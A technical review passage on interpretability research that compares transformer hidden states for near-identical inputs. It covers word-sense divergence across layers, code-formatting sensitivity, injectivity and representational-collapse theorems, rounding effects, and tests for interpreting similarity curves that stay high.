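The distances are raw cosines, not corrected against a random-pair baseline. Scott and colleagues argue that correcting them would only strengthen the result, because the senses are furthest apart in the middle layers, where work they cite found that hidden states in this kind of model are most alike.

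That argument doesn't fit GPT-2, where Ethayarajh's baseline was about 0.6 up to layer 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. With a baseline b, the rescaled distance is the raw distance divided by 1 − b, which for the middle layers gives

0.215 / (1 − 0.6) ≈ 0.54

In the late layers the rescaled distance is 0.167 / (1 − b), which is below 0.54 only if the baseline b is below about 0.69. Judging by Ethayarajh's figures, b is probably higher, in which case the two senses keep moving apart until the end. The calculation is rough because the baseline comes from other texts, but it makes the reconvergence in GPT-2 doubtful.

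The late-layer decline is better supported in the other two families, Llama and Qwen. Scott and colleagues cite a study by Ma and colleagues (2025) that did correct for anisotropy and also found that the separation of homonyms rose and then declined in late layers.

#### The growing divergence of predictions

GPT-2's KL divergence of 16.45 is surprisingly large. It means that tokens drawn from one prediction are, on geometric average, about 14 million times less probable under the other. Scott and colleagues attribute the infinite values to late-layer predictions that are nearly certain of a single token, but a language model is rarely that certain about the word after "The car trunk".

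This could be because the lens omits the final normalisation, which their description doesn't mention. Without it, longer states give larger logits. For example, if two tokens compete and the logit gap between them is +1 in one run and −1 in the other, the KL divergence is 0.46. If both states become ten times longer without changing direction, the gaps become +10 and −10, and the divergence rises to 10.

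GPT-2's hidden states do grow in length by roughly that much over its layers. If the code follows the written formula, KL divergence rises while cosine distance falls partly because only KL divergence depends on that length. The final predictions are certain to diverge somewhat in any case, because the researchers selected pairs for this. Repeating the measurement with the normalisation included would show how much of the increase in KL divergence remains.

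#### Swapping the states of ambiguous words

In a second experiment, Scott and colleagues copied the hidden state at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other. They used 66 to 86 homonym pairs per model, all with the word at the same position. In their published list of these pairs, the words before the target always differ, so the causal mask is less of a problem here. (It doesn't disappear entirely. In "The blue pen writes very smoothly" and "The large pen holds many pigs", neither adjective settles which kind of pen is meant.)

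They then counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens matched those of the sentence that supplied the state. For homonyms, copying in one direction gave:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

High overlap in late layers is largely guaranteed, because patching the last layer at the prediction position always copies the prediction. Scott and colleagues nevertheless regard the late figures as causal evidence that late states determine the output despite their similarity.

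The early figures aren't very informative either. The researchers kept only pairs whose top-ten lists overlapped by less than 0.4 before the swap, so an overlap of 0.34 could mean that the swap had no effect.

At the middle layers, an overlap of 0.66 to 0.79 means that the state at the ambiguous word already contains most of the context that matters for the next token. Later layers can still attend to the original sentence's earlier words, but they mostly don't undo the swap. The relevant information therefore arrives at or before the middle layers in all three models, and this conclusion doesn't depend on cosines or baselines.

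In a third experiment, which is harder to interpret, the researchers set the residual stream to zero at one layer at a time and measured how much of the later separation disappeared. In GPT-2, this removed about 100% of the cosine distance when done in early layers and 10% to 11% in late ones. In Qwen, the loss stayed near 100% until about layer 30 and then dropped to around 5%. In Llama, it was only 4% to 14% at any depth. The researchers infer that the three models depend on different layers.

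The Llama figures don't match the procedure as described. Llama's blocks have no bias terms, so a residual stream of zeros would remain zero through all later layers, leaving no angle to measure. The intervention must have removed only part of the stream. Without knowing which part, we can't use the contrast to say which layers matter.

### Why GPT-2's word senses seem to converge and diverge

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, report a different curve for the same model. They compared 15 pairs, such as "I walked along the river bank" and "I deposited money at the bank", in GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In GPT-2 the Euclidean distance between the two contexts grew from 0.11 at layer 0 to 0.67 at the last layer, with no late fall. The distance grew roughly fivefold in the other two models, while pairs with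 unambiguous words barely separated. They place the onset of separation at 20% to 25% of depth in all three models.

The choice of measure could produce such a disagreement. The Euclidean distance between two states of equal length is that length times √(2d), where d is their cosine distance. In GPT-2, d falls from 0.215 to 0.167, which shrinks the square root from 0.66 to 0.58. Euclidean distance still rises if the states grow by more than about 14% over the same layers. GPT-2's states become many times longer, so Euclidean distance would probably increase to the end even where cosine distance falls.

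Normalisation can remove this effect. If every state is scaled to length 1, Euclidean and cosine distance rise and fall together for any given pair. Pandey and colleagues describe their GPT-2 distances as measured in "normalized space" and use unit-length states for another of their measures. If they also used unit-length states here, the choice of distance can't explain the disagreement. Dividing the states at all layers by one constant is also normalisation, but it would leave the growth in place.

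Position is another candidate, since their method averages the hidden states over all tokens when a prompt has more than one. The curve would then compare whole sentences rather than the word "bank". But an average is hard to reconcile with the starting distance of 0.11, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.994 between unit vectors, because the two "bank" sentences share only three of their six words. A near-zero start would fit the hidden state at "bank" better.

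A more basic problem is that the caption of the figure showing these curves mentions "mock data". The caption also gives a 6.5-fold increase, while the text gives 5.6-fold, and the text's own distances of 0.11 and 0.67 imply 6.1-fold. The text has the distance in GPT-2 rising from about layer 5, which in a 12-layer model is 42% of depth rather than 20% to 25%. Until someone repeats the measurement on identifiable data, this study is very weak evidence against a late fall.

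The study by Scott and colleagues contains a better-documented disagreement, between the cosine distance of hidden states and the cosine distance of the logit vectors decoded from them. For polysemes in GPT-2, the distance between hidden states rose from 0.064 to 0.188 and then fell to 0.153, while the distance between logit vectors rose from 0.101 to 0.290 to 0.410. Both measures used the same pairs, model and layers, and differed only in that the logits came from multiplying the hidden states by the unembedding matrix. This matrix can shrink a component that the two states share and stretch the directions in which they differ, so the distance between logits can grow across layers while the distance between hidden states falls.

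### The same program in different tokens

Reformatting a program can change its tokens without changing its meaning. For example, adding a space after the dot in ".factorial" replaces the tokens ".factor" and "ial" with "." and " factorial". *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) applied 24 such reformatting rules to Java and Python programs. Six changed the naming style of variables and functions, and eighteen added spaces.

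Nine models were tested on fixing bugs, summarising code and translating it between the two languages. When a rule altered an input, the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in an average of 9.26% of cases for naming rules and 8.29% for spacing rules. Larger models were usually more stable, but none was fully stable.

Li and colleagues compared the hidden states of their best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, before and after each change, at the last token of every altered stretch. In the example, they compared the hidden state at "ial" with the one at " factorial". The cosine similarity was almost 0 at the input, rose through the early layers, mostly levelled off in the middle layers and dropped at the last layer.

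This curve is nearly the reverse of the one we'd expect at "is" in the running pair, because here the compared tokens themselves differ. A rise in similarity suggests that the model has begun to represent the two spellings alike. Li and colleagues attribute the models' sensitivity to the early layers, but low similarity at layer 0 follows directly from using different tokens and would occur even if the model handled the change perfectly.

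Anisotropy could also explain the rising similarity, whether or not the model recognised that the code was equivalent. The study has no random-pair baseline, but two of its spacing rules provide a partial substitute. One adds a space inside empty brackets, turning "()" into "( )", and the other adds a space between a closing bracket and a dot. Similarity stayed low in the middle layers under both rules. Unrelated states in those layers are therefore unlikely to have very high cosines, so anisotropy alone probably doesn't explain the increase under the other rules.

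Li and colleagues interpret the two exceptions as cases where the model treats the old and new code as having different meanings. Both new forms are rare on GitHub. "( )" was 0.14% as common as "()" in Java and 0.09% as common in Python, and the spaced version of the bracket and dot was 0.06% as common as the usual one. These were the lowest ratios among the rules they counted.

The compared tokens may also not be equivalent. Before the change, the last token can be "()", which covers both brackets, but afterwards it is only the closing bracket. Their states could differ because the tokens have different roles, even if the model handles both versions equally well. Comparing the next token that the two programs share would avoid this problem.

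Low similarity didn't reliably mean worse performance. In the same 32-billion-parameter model, adding a space between the bracket and the dot left accuracy on the Java tasks unchanged at 70.41%, although gains and losses on individual tasks may have cancelled out. Adding a space before a semicolon lowered accuracy by 3.36 percentage points, more than any other Java rule, but Li and colleagues don't list it among the rules with low similarity.

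Each rule changes every matching place in a program, so these aren't minimal pairs in the strict sense. A hidden state near the end of the program can reflect dozens of earlier edits as well as the one at its own position. The curves therefore show how the model represents two formatting styles, not how the effect of one added space develops.

The drop at the last layer may partly come from the software, since Li and colleagues used the Transformers library, which normalises the last state before storing it. But some of the drop is probably real, because Scott and colleagues used different software and also found that states move apart in the last layer of Qwen2.5-32B, the general-purpose model of the same family and size.

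### Different meanings in almost the same words

A pair can separate by some measure while its shared wording still outweighs the difference in meaning. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested for this with triplets. One triplet from their data is:

- anchor: "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
- paraphrase: "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
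- distractor: "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

The anchor and distractor are a minimal pair. At each layer, they scale the hidden states to length 1 and compute the Euclidean distance D between every two of them. A triplet passes if

D(anchor, paraphrase) < min{D(anchor, distractor), D(paraphrase, distractor)}

A layer's success rate is the share of triplets that pass. This test is stricter than the triplet accuracy described earlier because the distractor must be further from the paraphrase as well as from the anchor. If each of the three distances were equally likely to be the smallest, a third of the triplets would pass by chance, compared with half for triplet accuracy.

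Rizwan and colleagues used 4,752 caption triplets from the SugarCrepe++ test set and 125,000 triplets built from CounterFact, a collection of factual prompts. They ran base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two embedding models trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. They tested the average hidden state and the hidden state at the last token.

#### A weak region in the middle

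With averaged states, the models' success at placing the paraphrase closer than the distractor often dipped in the middle layers, then recovered and levelled off higher up. With last-token states, success stagnated or improved slowly over the same middle layers, and the models became more reliable only in later layers. Base and instruction-tuned versions performed alike until about halfway through the layers, then the tuned versions improved faster.

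Rizwan and colleagues locate the weak region at roughly 40% to 60% of depth. Around the same depth, linear classifiers trained to identify the input token from its hidden state performed worst, and scores on several standard tests of text embeddings fell or stopped improving. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the middle layers have suppressed some of the wording before they have fully organised the meaning.

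In the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, 40% to 60% of depth corresponds to layers 11 to 17. Most of these layers are in the group where Scott and colleagues found the largest distances between two uses of an ambiguous word. Both results can be true, because the state at "bank" may depend heavily on the sentence around it while the average over a whole sentence still places "inside of a building" closer to "outside of a building" than to a reworded description of the same scene.

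Averaging gives the distractor a head start. Suppose every distinct word in the motorcycle sentences has a unit vector at right angles to all the others. The anchor and distractor each have eight words and share seven, so their averages have a cosine of 7/8, or 0.88. The paraphrase has six words and shares three of them with the anchor, which gives

3 / (√8 × √6) ≈ 0.43

The triplet already fails at the input embeddings, so attention has to reverse that result. This is harder when an edit only reorders words. "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" and "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake" contain the same words, so their average input embeddings are identical in models without position vectors.

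This arithmetic explains why early layers fail, but not why the middle layers do worse. The cause may be a token with a massive activation, which would dominate the averages and leave small residual differences to determine the order of the distances between them. Scott and colleagues cite work that traces a compression of the middle layers to such activations. But Rizwan and colleagues also found the dip when they trained a linear classifier on the averaged states, and a classifier can learn to ignore a component that hardly varies. Repeating the triplet test with standardised dimensions, or without the dominant token, would help show whether the token causes the dip.

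#### The last token and the type of edit

On CounterFact, last-token states did consistently worse than averaged states. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that wording affects a single position more strongly and that one token doesn't contain enough of the sentence. The prompts' endings may also matter. In one triplet, the anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". The anchor and distractor both end in "from", so their last-token states start out identical, while the paraphrase's last-token state starts from the embedding of "to".

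The gap between the two methods was smaller on SugarCrepe++, where most of the printed examples end in a full stop. That fits this explanation, but the two test sets also differ in other ways. A set of paraphrases that all end in the same word would test it properly.

The embedding models separated the CounterFact triplets almost perfectly, because the distractor names a different person or thing. SugarCrepe++ was harder. The models did best when the edit changed a caption's main object, and struggled when it changed only an attribute ("open" pizza boxes to "closed" ones) or a relation ("inside" to "outside"). Training a model specifically for similarity of meaning evidently doesn't remove the influence of wording.

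A triplet can fail even when the model retains the distinction between "inside" and "outside", because the test fails whenever replacing one with the other moves the vector less than rewording the sentence does. At a layer where the triplet test still fails, a minimal pair could fall well below the bound set by control pairs and so count as separated.

### Effects of edit, position, measure and model

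The table below adds five studies from earlier sections. The last column gives each study's reported result, so it includes the GPT-2 curve with doubtful data.

| Study | Edit | Position | Measure | Where the runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott and colleagues | sense of a word | ambiguous word | raw cosine distance | most in the middle layers, then partly less |
| Pandey and colleagues | sense of a word | sentence average, as described | normalised Euclidean distance | increasingly up to the last layer |
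| Li and colleagues | formatting of code | last token of each changed stretch | raw cosine similarity | most at the input, less in the middle, more again at the end |
| Rizwan and colleagues | meaning, with wording nearly fixed | average or last token | order of distances in a triplet | meaning outweighs wording more often in later layers |
| *LinguaMap* | language of the prompt | average | cosine similarity | little in Bloom's middle layers, strongly near the end |
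| Marín | right or wrong answer | last token | cosine similarity | most at intermediate layers in the two larger models |
| Labiosa and colleagues | typing errors | average | raw cosine distance | early in two models, increasingly with depth in three |
| Han and colleagues | names and format of numbers | answer token | top token of the logit lens | from layers 9 to 17 on average, where the answer failed |
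| Venkatesh | one word in a list | last token | top token of the logit lens | from layer 22 of 28 |

Most of these studies differ in several columns at once, and often in the model too, so comparing their layer numbers can't show why the depths differ. Comparisons within a single study are more useful because they can hold most other choices fixed.

The choice of edit clearly affects similarity in the code study. Li and colleagues used the same model, rule for choosing positions and similarity measure throughout, and most formatting changes led to high similarity in the middle layers, but two did not. The choice of position explains why their curves differ in shape from those for ambiguous words, since only the code study compares states at different tokens.

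Differences between models are clearest in Labiosa and colleagues' results, where the same typing errors had effects that shrank with depth in some models and grew in others. Distances between word senses also vary by model, measuring 0.215 in the middle layers of GPT-2 and 0.63 in those of Qwen. Those two figures are less informative, because the models' baseline distances between random pairs may differ just as much.

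The choice of measure can change even the direction of the curve. In GPT-2, the senses of a polyseme partly reconverge in the late layers by hidden-state distance but continue to separate by logit distance. The swapping experiment doesn't require choosing between these distances, and it shows that most of the relevant context has reached the ambiguous word by the middle layers. But it concerns only the token after that word, so it doesn't show when the model would separate two whole sentences or arrive at different answers to a question.

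## What it means when two inputs stay similar to the last layers

Suppose the similarity curve for a pair stays above 0.99 up to the last layer, and the model gives both inputs the same answer although they need different ones. The hidden states may still differ in a way that barely lowers the score, and later computation may or may not use that difference. The error may also have another cause. The high similarity therefore doesn't establish that the model fails to distinguish the inputs, or that such a failure explains the error.

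### Can two inputs produce the same hidden state?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that the map from prompts to last-token states is almost surely injective, which means that with exact arithmetic, two different prompts have probability zero of ending in the same hidden state. This holds even though several operations in a transformer discard information on their own. Normalisation gives almost the same output for a vector and for twice that vector, and attention averages many vectors into one.

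The theorem applies to models with a causal mask, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. The ReLU activation function fails this condition because it has a kink at zero, but all 18 models the paper surveys, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, use functions that meet it.

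For the proof, write r(s; θ) for the last-token state of prompt s in a model with weights θ, and define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The two prompts collide at exactly the weights where h is zero. Because h is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. For example, if a model had a single weight w and mapped one prompt to w² and the other to 3w, the prompts would collide only at w = 0 and w = 3. A weight drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of equaling either value.

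One set of weights that separates the prompts is enough to show that h isn't zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, Nikolaou and colleagues choose weights that reduce the last state to an embedding plus a position vector. If they differ earlier, as the running pair does in the country, one attention head can direct the last token's attention almost entirely to the first token that differs. Training preserves the result because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it to zero volume. The result holds for all pairs at once because there are only finitely many prompts up to the maximum length. It also holds after each layer because the layers up to that point form a smaller transformer.

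"Almost surely" refers to the random initial weights, not to the prompts, so with probability one, a model separates every pair of prompts. Someone would have to construct an exception, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding.

The theorem also assumes real numbers, but a computer stores each weight with a limited number of digits. This allows only finitely many weight settings, and a finite set has no volume, so the theorem can't strictly rule out a collision at any of them.

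A second gap in the proof sketch is that it separates prompts of different lengths with a position vector, which Llama-type models don't add to their embeddings. If a prompt to such a model contains only copies of the token "1", attention at every position averages identical vectors, so the last state is exactly the same after three copies as after four. Many models put a special start token before every prompt, which makes the two states differ.

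### The closest pairs in practice

A positive distance can still be very small, so Nikolaou and colleagues measured distances directly. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token states of all five billion pairs. None collided in any model or layer. They then built prompts that should all lead to the same next token. The smallest Euclidean distances were:

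| Prompts | Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Sampled text | Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Translation, different separators | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.694 | 1.632 | 4.202 |
| Translation, different separators | Mistral-7B | 0.207 | 1.056 | 2.348 |
| Addition, different separators | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.789 | 2.126 | 8.245 |
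| Addition, different separators | Mistral-7B | 0.222 | 1.664 | 4.362 |
| Different openings, same ending | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.046 | 0.733 | 6.227 |
| Different openings, same ending | Mistral-7B | 0.012 | 0.265 | 3.494 |

The separator prompts are the closest to minimal pairs. Each gives two worked examples, such as "Hello -> Bonjour", and then asks for the translation of "House". Other versions replace every arrow with a colon, an equals sign or a dash, which doesn't change the correct answer. The last-layer states were still at least 4.2 apart in Llama. However, the compared states are at the separator, so the two runs start from different embeddings there.

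The inputs in the last two rows avoid this problem. They are 10,000 random openings from Wikipedia, each followed by the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, so the last token is the same and the next word is always "dog". Still, no two states were closer than 6.2 in Llama's last layer. Inputs can therefore have clearly different states at the read-out position and lead to the same prediction.

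The rows shouldn't be ranked, because a minimum over five billion pairs will tend to be lower than a minimum over the roughly 140,000 separator pairs. The rise with depth isn't evidence of growing separation, since hidden states also get longer. The Llama figure of 0.620 is uncertain, because another comparison in the paper gives 1.274 for what seems to be the same measurement.

A further search added every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten closest prompts and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model without finding a collision. That is about ten times the 34 billion pairs of single tokens that the paper gives for Gemma 3's vocabulary, so the search evidently compared only continuations of the same prompt. Those continuations differ in their last token, so they are separate from the start. The search is a weaker test of pairs like "France" and "Poland", where the read-out token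 is the same and the difference can reach it only through attention.

The closest pairs in the original sample were nearly identical pieces of Python code, most of which differed only in line breaks at the end.

### Long sequences and repeated tokens

Theory also predicts that the hidden states of two different prompts can become similar when the prompts end in repetition. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a sequence of n tokens with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. It proves that the difference between the two last-token states shrinks towards zero as n grows, if the token vectors stay bounded and the effect of position fades with distance. The paper calls this representational collapse.

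The proof assumes that attention scores are bounded, so each token's share of the attention goes to zero as the sequence grows. In a long sequence, the extra token gets almost no attention and barely changes the other tokens' shares. Both sequences end in the same token, so the residual stream carries the same vector forward in both. The last token's states are therefore almost equal after the first layer, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

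To see how fast this can happen, take a start token with vector s, followed by n copies of "1" with vector v, and a head that attends equally to every position. Its output at the last token is

(s + n v) / (n + 1) = v + (s − v) / (n + 1)

With one more copy, n + 1 becomes n + 2, so the two outputs differ by

(s − v) / [(n + 1)(n + 2)]

For 9 copies, this is 1/110 of the difference between s and v. It falls to 1/2,652 for 50 copies and about a millionth for 1,000 copies, but it never reaches zero.

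The same formula shows why the two theorems are compatible. Injectivity means that the states of two different prompts are always some positive distance apart, and collapse means that this distance can be arbitrarily small if the prompts are long enough.

Neither theorem gives the sequence length at which this matters. If attention scores range over 10 units, one token can receive about 22,000 (e^10) times the weight of another, so a trained head could keep its attention on one token in a sequence of thousands.

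Barbero and colleagues measured how similar the last-layer states of nearly identical inputs become in Gemma 7B. They asked the model to count the ones in a sequence, and compared each sequence of ones with one that was a digit longer. At about 50 digits, the largest difference in any entry of the last-layer states was close to machine precision. The difference shrank more slowly when random digits came before the repeated digit. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

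Models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. Two entries in that range that differ by 1/2,652 will usually round to the same value, but a hidden state has thousands of entries, and two states become identical only if every entry matches. If 3,000 entries each differed by 1/2,652 and lay at random between the representable values, about 5% of them, or around 145, would round to different values and end up a full 1/128 apart. Rounding can therefore enlarge some differences while it erases others, so states whose differences are near machine precision aren't necessarily identical.

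Rounding can also produce exact equality. A bfloat16 total that grows by 1 at each step stops at 256, because the format can't represent 257 and rounds it back down. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) uses this kind of fixed point to show that, in a class of transformers it defines, after enough repetitions of a token, one more leaves the prediction unchanged. In 32-bit arithmetic, which accelerators typically use for such sums, the total wouldn't stop until about 16.8 million.

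The effect of rounding depends on whether it is applied to a model's weights or its hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues reduced model weights to 8 or 4 bits and found no collisions, but rounding the weights produces a different model, whose hidden states can still take finely spaced values. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) instead rounded the hidden states of LLaMA-3 and Qwen models and found no collisions at full precision or 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

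That study also found that the hardest pairs came closer together, relative to the difference between their inputs, as the context got longer. In GPT-2, however, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance rose with prompt length and then levelled off. Both results can be right, because ordinary prompts rarely differ only in how often they repeat their last token.

The proof of the collapse theorem also doesn't fully cover current models. It assumes that the effect of position fades with distance, but Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true of RoPE, the position method that Llama and Gemma use. In their simulations of a single untrained layer, the states converged under all four position methods they tried, including RoPE. This makes the result plausible for trained models but doesn't extend the proof to them.

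*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the 2024 proof covers only a repeated last token. For the running pair, equal attention over n tokens would shrink the difference between "France" and "Poland" to 1/n of its original size, which falls much more slowly than 1/n². A trained model can also attend to the country directly. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) derives a limit for very long contexts in which the last state depends only on the current token, so a model that still outputs the right capital hasn't reached that limit.

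### Small distances in ordinary sentences

In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) report that hidden states can stay close in ordinary sentences as well. Using a Llama-style model with one billion parameters, they put pairs of words into template sentences, recorded the state at the word that changed, and measured the Euclidean distance between the two states. The pairs were homophones such as "their" and "there", numbers such as 1847 and 1849, and specialist terms such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen". For all three kinds, the average distance stayed near zero until the last few layers, and for numbers it was still small at the end.

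Jaiswal and colleagues connect this pattern with rare tokens. Training adjusts a token's embedding only when that token appears. They estimate that over 200 billion tokens of training, the rarest tokens receive about 1,660 updates and the most common about 1.66 billion. Rare tokens would then have short, noisy embeddings that are hard to tell apart. But "their" and "there" are among the most common words in English, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

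The absolute distances may also be misleading, because hidden states get longer with depth. If two states grew in length from 1 to 100 while their cosine stayed at 0.9, the distance between them would rise from 0.45 to 45. On a colour scale that runs to 45, the early layers would look like zero, and the late jump would be due entirely to length. Jaiswal and colleagues don't divide the distances by the lengths of the states, so growth in length could account for some or all of the pattern. Plotting relative distance or cosine would show how much.

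A small absolute distance is also not necessarily small for the next block, which first normalises the state. If the states have 4,096 entries, normalisation stretches both to length 64 and increases their distance from 0.45 to about 29. This affects the paper's theoretical argument. If two states are δ apart and a feed-forward block magnifies distances by at most a factor L, its outputs are at most Lδ apart. When the task needs outputs that are C apart, at least one output must be wrong by

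(C − Lδ) / 2

or more. The bound is correct, but L has to include the magnification from normalisation, which is largest when states are short. With a large enough L, the bound no longer rules anything out.

Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that once the intermediate layers erase a distinction, later layers can't recover it. That is true if the two runs' representations become exactly equal at the edited position. All earlier positions are already identical, so later layers would receive identical inputs. But the distances in their experiment rise again in the last layers, so the intermediate layers never erased the distinction.

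TIDE proposes a remedy of the same name, which adds a vector that depends only on the token to the residual stream at every layer. This increased the distances between states, and the largest version raised a one-billion-parameter model's average on eight benchmarks from 61.4 to 63.7. Prediction loss fell most for rare tokens. However, the added vectors separate the states by design, and the tables that store them give the model extra capacity, so these results don't link closeness to errors. That would require checking whether the original model confuses ibuprofen with acetaminophen where the difference matters, and whether it does so more often when the distance between their states is smaller relative to the states' length.

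### When a surviving difference has no effect

Even a difference that is certainly present may be hard to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states at one layer. Working from left to right, it tries possible tokens until one reproduces the recorded state at each position. It made no errors on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each for GPT-2 Small. SIPIT uses the states at every position, whereas *Rep2Text* (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct text from the last token's state alone, in Llama-3.1-8B. A score for word overlap with the original fell from about 0.60 for texts of 8 tokens to 0.36 for texts of 64.

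Nikolaou and colleagues infer that when a probe fails, it isn't because information is missing. With exact arithmetic, that follows from the theorem. But the theorem also implies that the information is present for nearly every pair of inputs, so its presence explains very little about a model's behaviour. That behaviour depends on whether the later layers respond to the difference.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested how strongly they respond. Let A and B be the last-token states of two prompts after the first layer. The researchers ran the first prompt but replaced A with the mixture

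A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the last-layer state moved from its normal value.

For a pair of prompts ending in "the street was very" and "the street was in", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For a pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a roughly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that trained models have stable regions, areas where the output hardly responds to small changes in the hidden state. They suggest that prompts with similar meanings tend to share a region.

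In 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training, and almost absent in untrained models. The main experiments used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Results were similar for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma. The jump was less sharp but still clear when the researchers intervened after layer 7 of a 28-layer Qwen2 model.

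The link with meaning is less certain because it rests largely on a few hand-written pairs, and the contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. The plots also rescale every curve to end at 1, so a straight line may represent a very small change in output. These are early results from models that are small by current standards. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* proves a continuity property for transformers with a causal mask, but it doesn't establish where the boundaries lie in trained models.

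If stable regions exist, the similarity of two states is a poor guide to whether their outputs match near a region's boundary. Suppose states A and B have length 1 and are at right angles, and the output jumps between α = 0.48 and α = 0.52 on the straight line from A (α = 0) to B (α = 1). The states at those two points have a cosine of 0.997 but lead to different outputs, while the states at α = 0 and α = 0.4 have a cosine of only 0.83 and lead to nearly the same output.

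The experiments give no reason to think that many natural pairs sit so close to a boundary. The unmixed states, at α = 0 and α = 1, were usually in the flat parts of the curve, and the states near the jump were mixtures that ordinary text may never produce. A tiny difference could still be decisive, but a researcher has to demonstrate that for each pair.

### Six explanations for a high curve

A curve that stays high to the last layers has at least six possible explanations:

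| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model correctly ignores the edit | Compare the correct answers, and run similar pairs whose answers differ | The answer should stay the same here, and the other pairs do separate |
| Rounding has merged the states | Run the whole model again in 32-bit precision | The states are identical in 16 bits but differ in 32 |
| The score is insensitive | Correct the score, and train a classifier on the same states | The corrected score falls, or the classifier succeeds on new pairs |
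| The curve shows the wrong position | Plot every position from the edit to the token before the answers diverge | The states separate elsewhere |
| The difference is present but unused | Enlarge the difference and measure the output | A classifier detects it, but enlarging it has no more effect than a random change |
| A small difference decides the output | Compare the predictions, then swap the states | The predictions differ, and the swap reverses them |

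The quickest test is to compare the final predictions. If they differ, the model distinguishes the inputs, regardless of the similarity curve. As the logit lens arithmetic showed, hidden states with a cosine of 0.99 can produce opposite answers. Swapping the hidden states at the read-out position then shows whether the small difference there is enough to reverse the answer. The swap is informative only before the last layer.

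If both predictions are the same, the next step is to check whether they should be. For the earlier control prompt, "Spain, unlike France, has its capital in", a high similarity curve at "in" may be correct, but a model that did not use the second country at all would produce the same curve. The matching test prompt, "Unlike Spain, France has its capital in", checks for this because its answer depends on the second country.

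In the remaining cases, the model wrongly gives the same answer to two inputs that need different ones. The researcher should first rule out an insensitive similarity score, since it can accompany any of the other explanations. A dominant dimension or mean pooling can keep a cosine near 1 even when the states differ clearly. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues compared 1,000 continuations of each of 100 prompts and found that the last layer had by far the highest anisotropy (on a different measure from the average cosine) but also the largest minimum distance between states. States can therefore crowd in one direction without merging. If the researcher uses a classifier to look for a hidden difference, some test pairs should use wording that wasn't in its training data.

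To test whether rounding explains the similarity, the researcher has to repeat the whole run in 32-bit precision, because converting stored 16-bit states to 32 bits doesn't restore the lost digits. If the states now separate but the model still gives the wrong answer, rounding affected the measurement, but rounding alone doesn't explain the error.

Ordinary patching is of little use for finding an unused difference when both runs give the same wrong answer, since the copied state comes from a run that produces that answer too. A better test exaggerates the difference. If x and y are the states of the two runs at one layer and position, replace y in its own run with

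y + k(y − x)

for increasing values of k, and measure the logit gap between the two correct answers. Suppose the gap moves towards the right answer and the prediction changes at k = 5. Later layers can then use the difference, but at its normal size it is too weak. If the gap moves no more than it does for random vectors of the same length, those layers probably don't use the difference at that position for this task. Large values of k take the state outside its natural range, so a changed answer at k = 100 would be weak evidence.

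### Counting 49 and 50 ones

The counting task from Barbero and colleagues shows how these tests work together. Two prompts contain the question "How many ones are in the following sequence?", followed by 49 ones in one prompt and 50 in the other. In a hypothetical result, a model answers "50" to both, and the last-layer cosine similarity at the read-out position is 0.9999.

The correct answers differ, so the model would be wrong to ignore the edit. But a model that writes one digit at a time should begin its answer with "5" for both 50 and 51 ones, so high similarity at the end of those prompts would be correct, and the states would need to separate only after the "5". With 49 and 50 ones, the first digits differ, so the states would need to separate by the end of the prompt.

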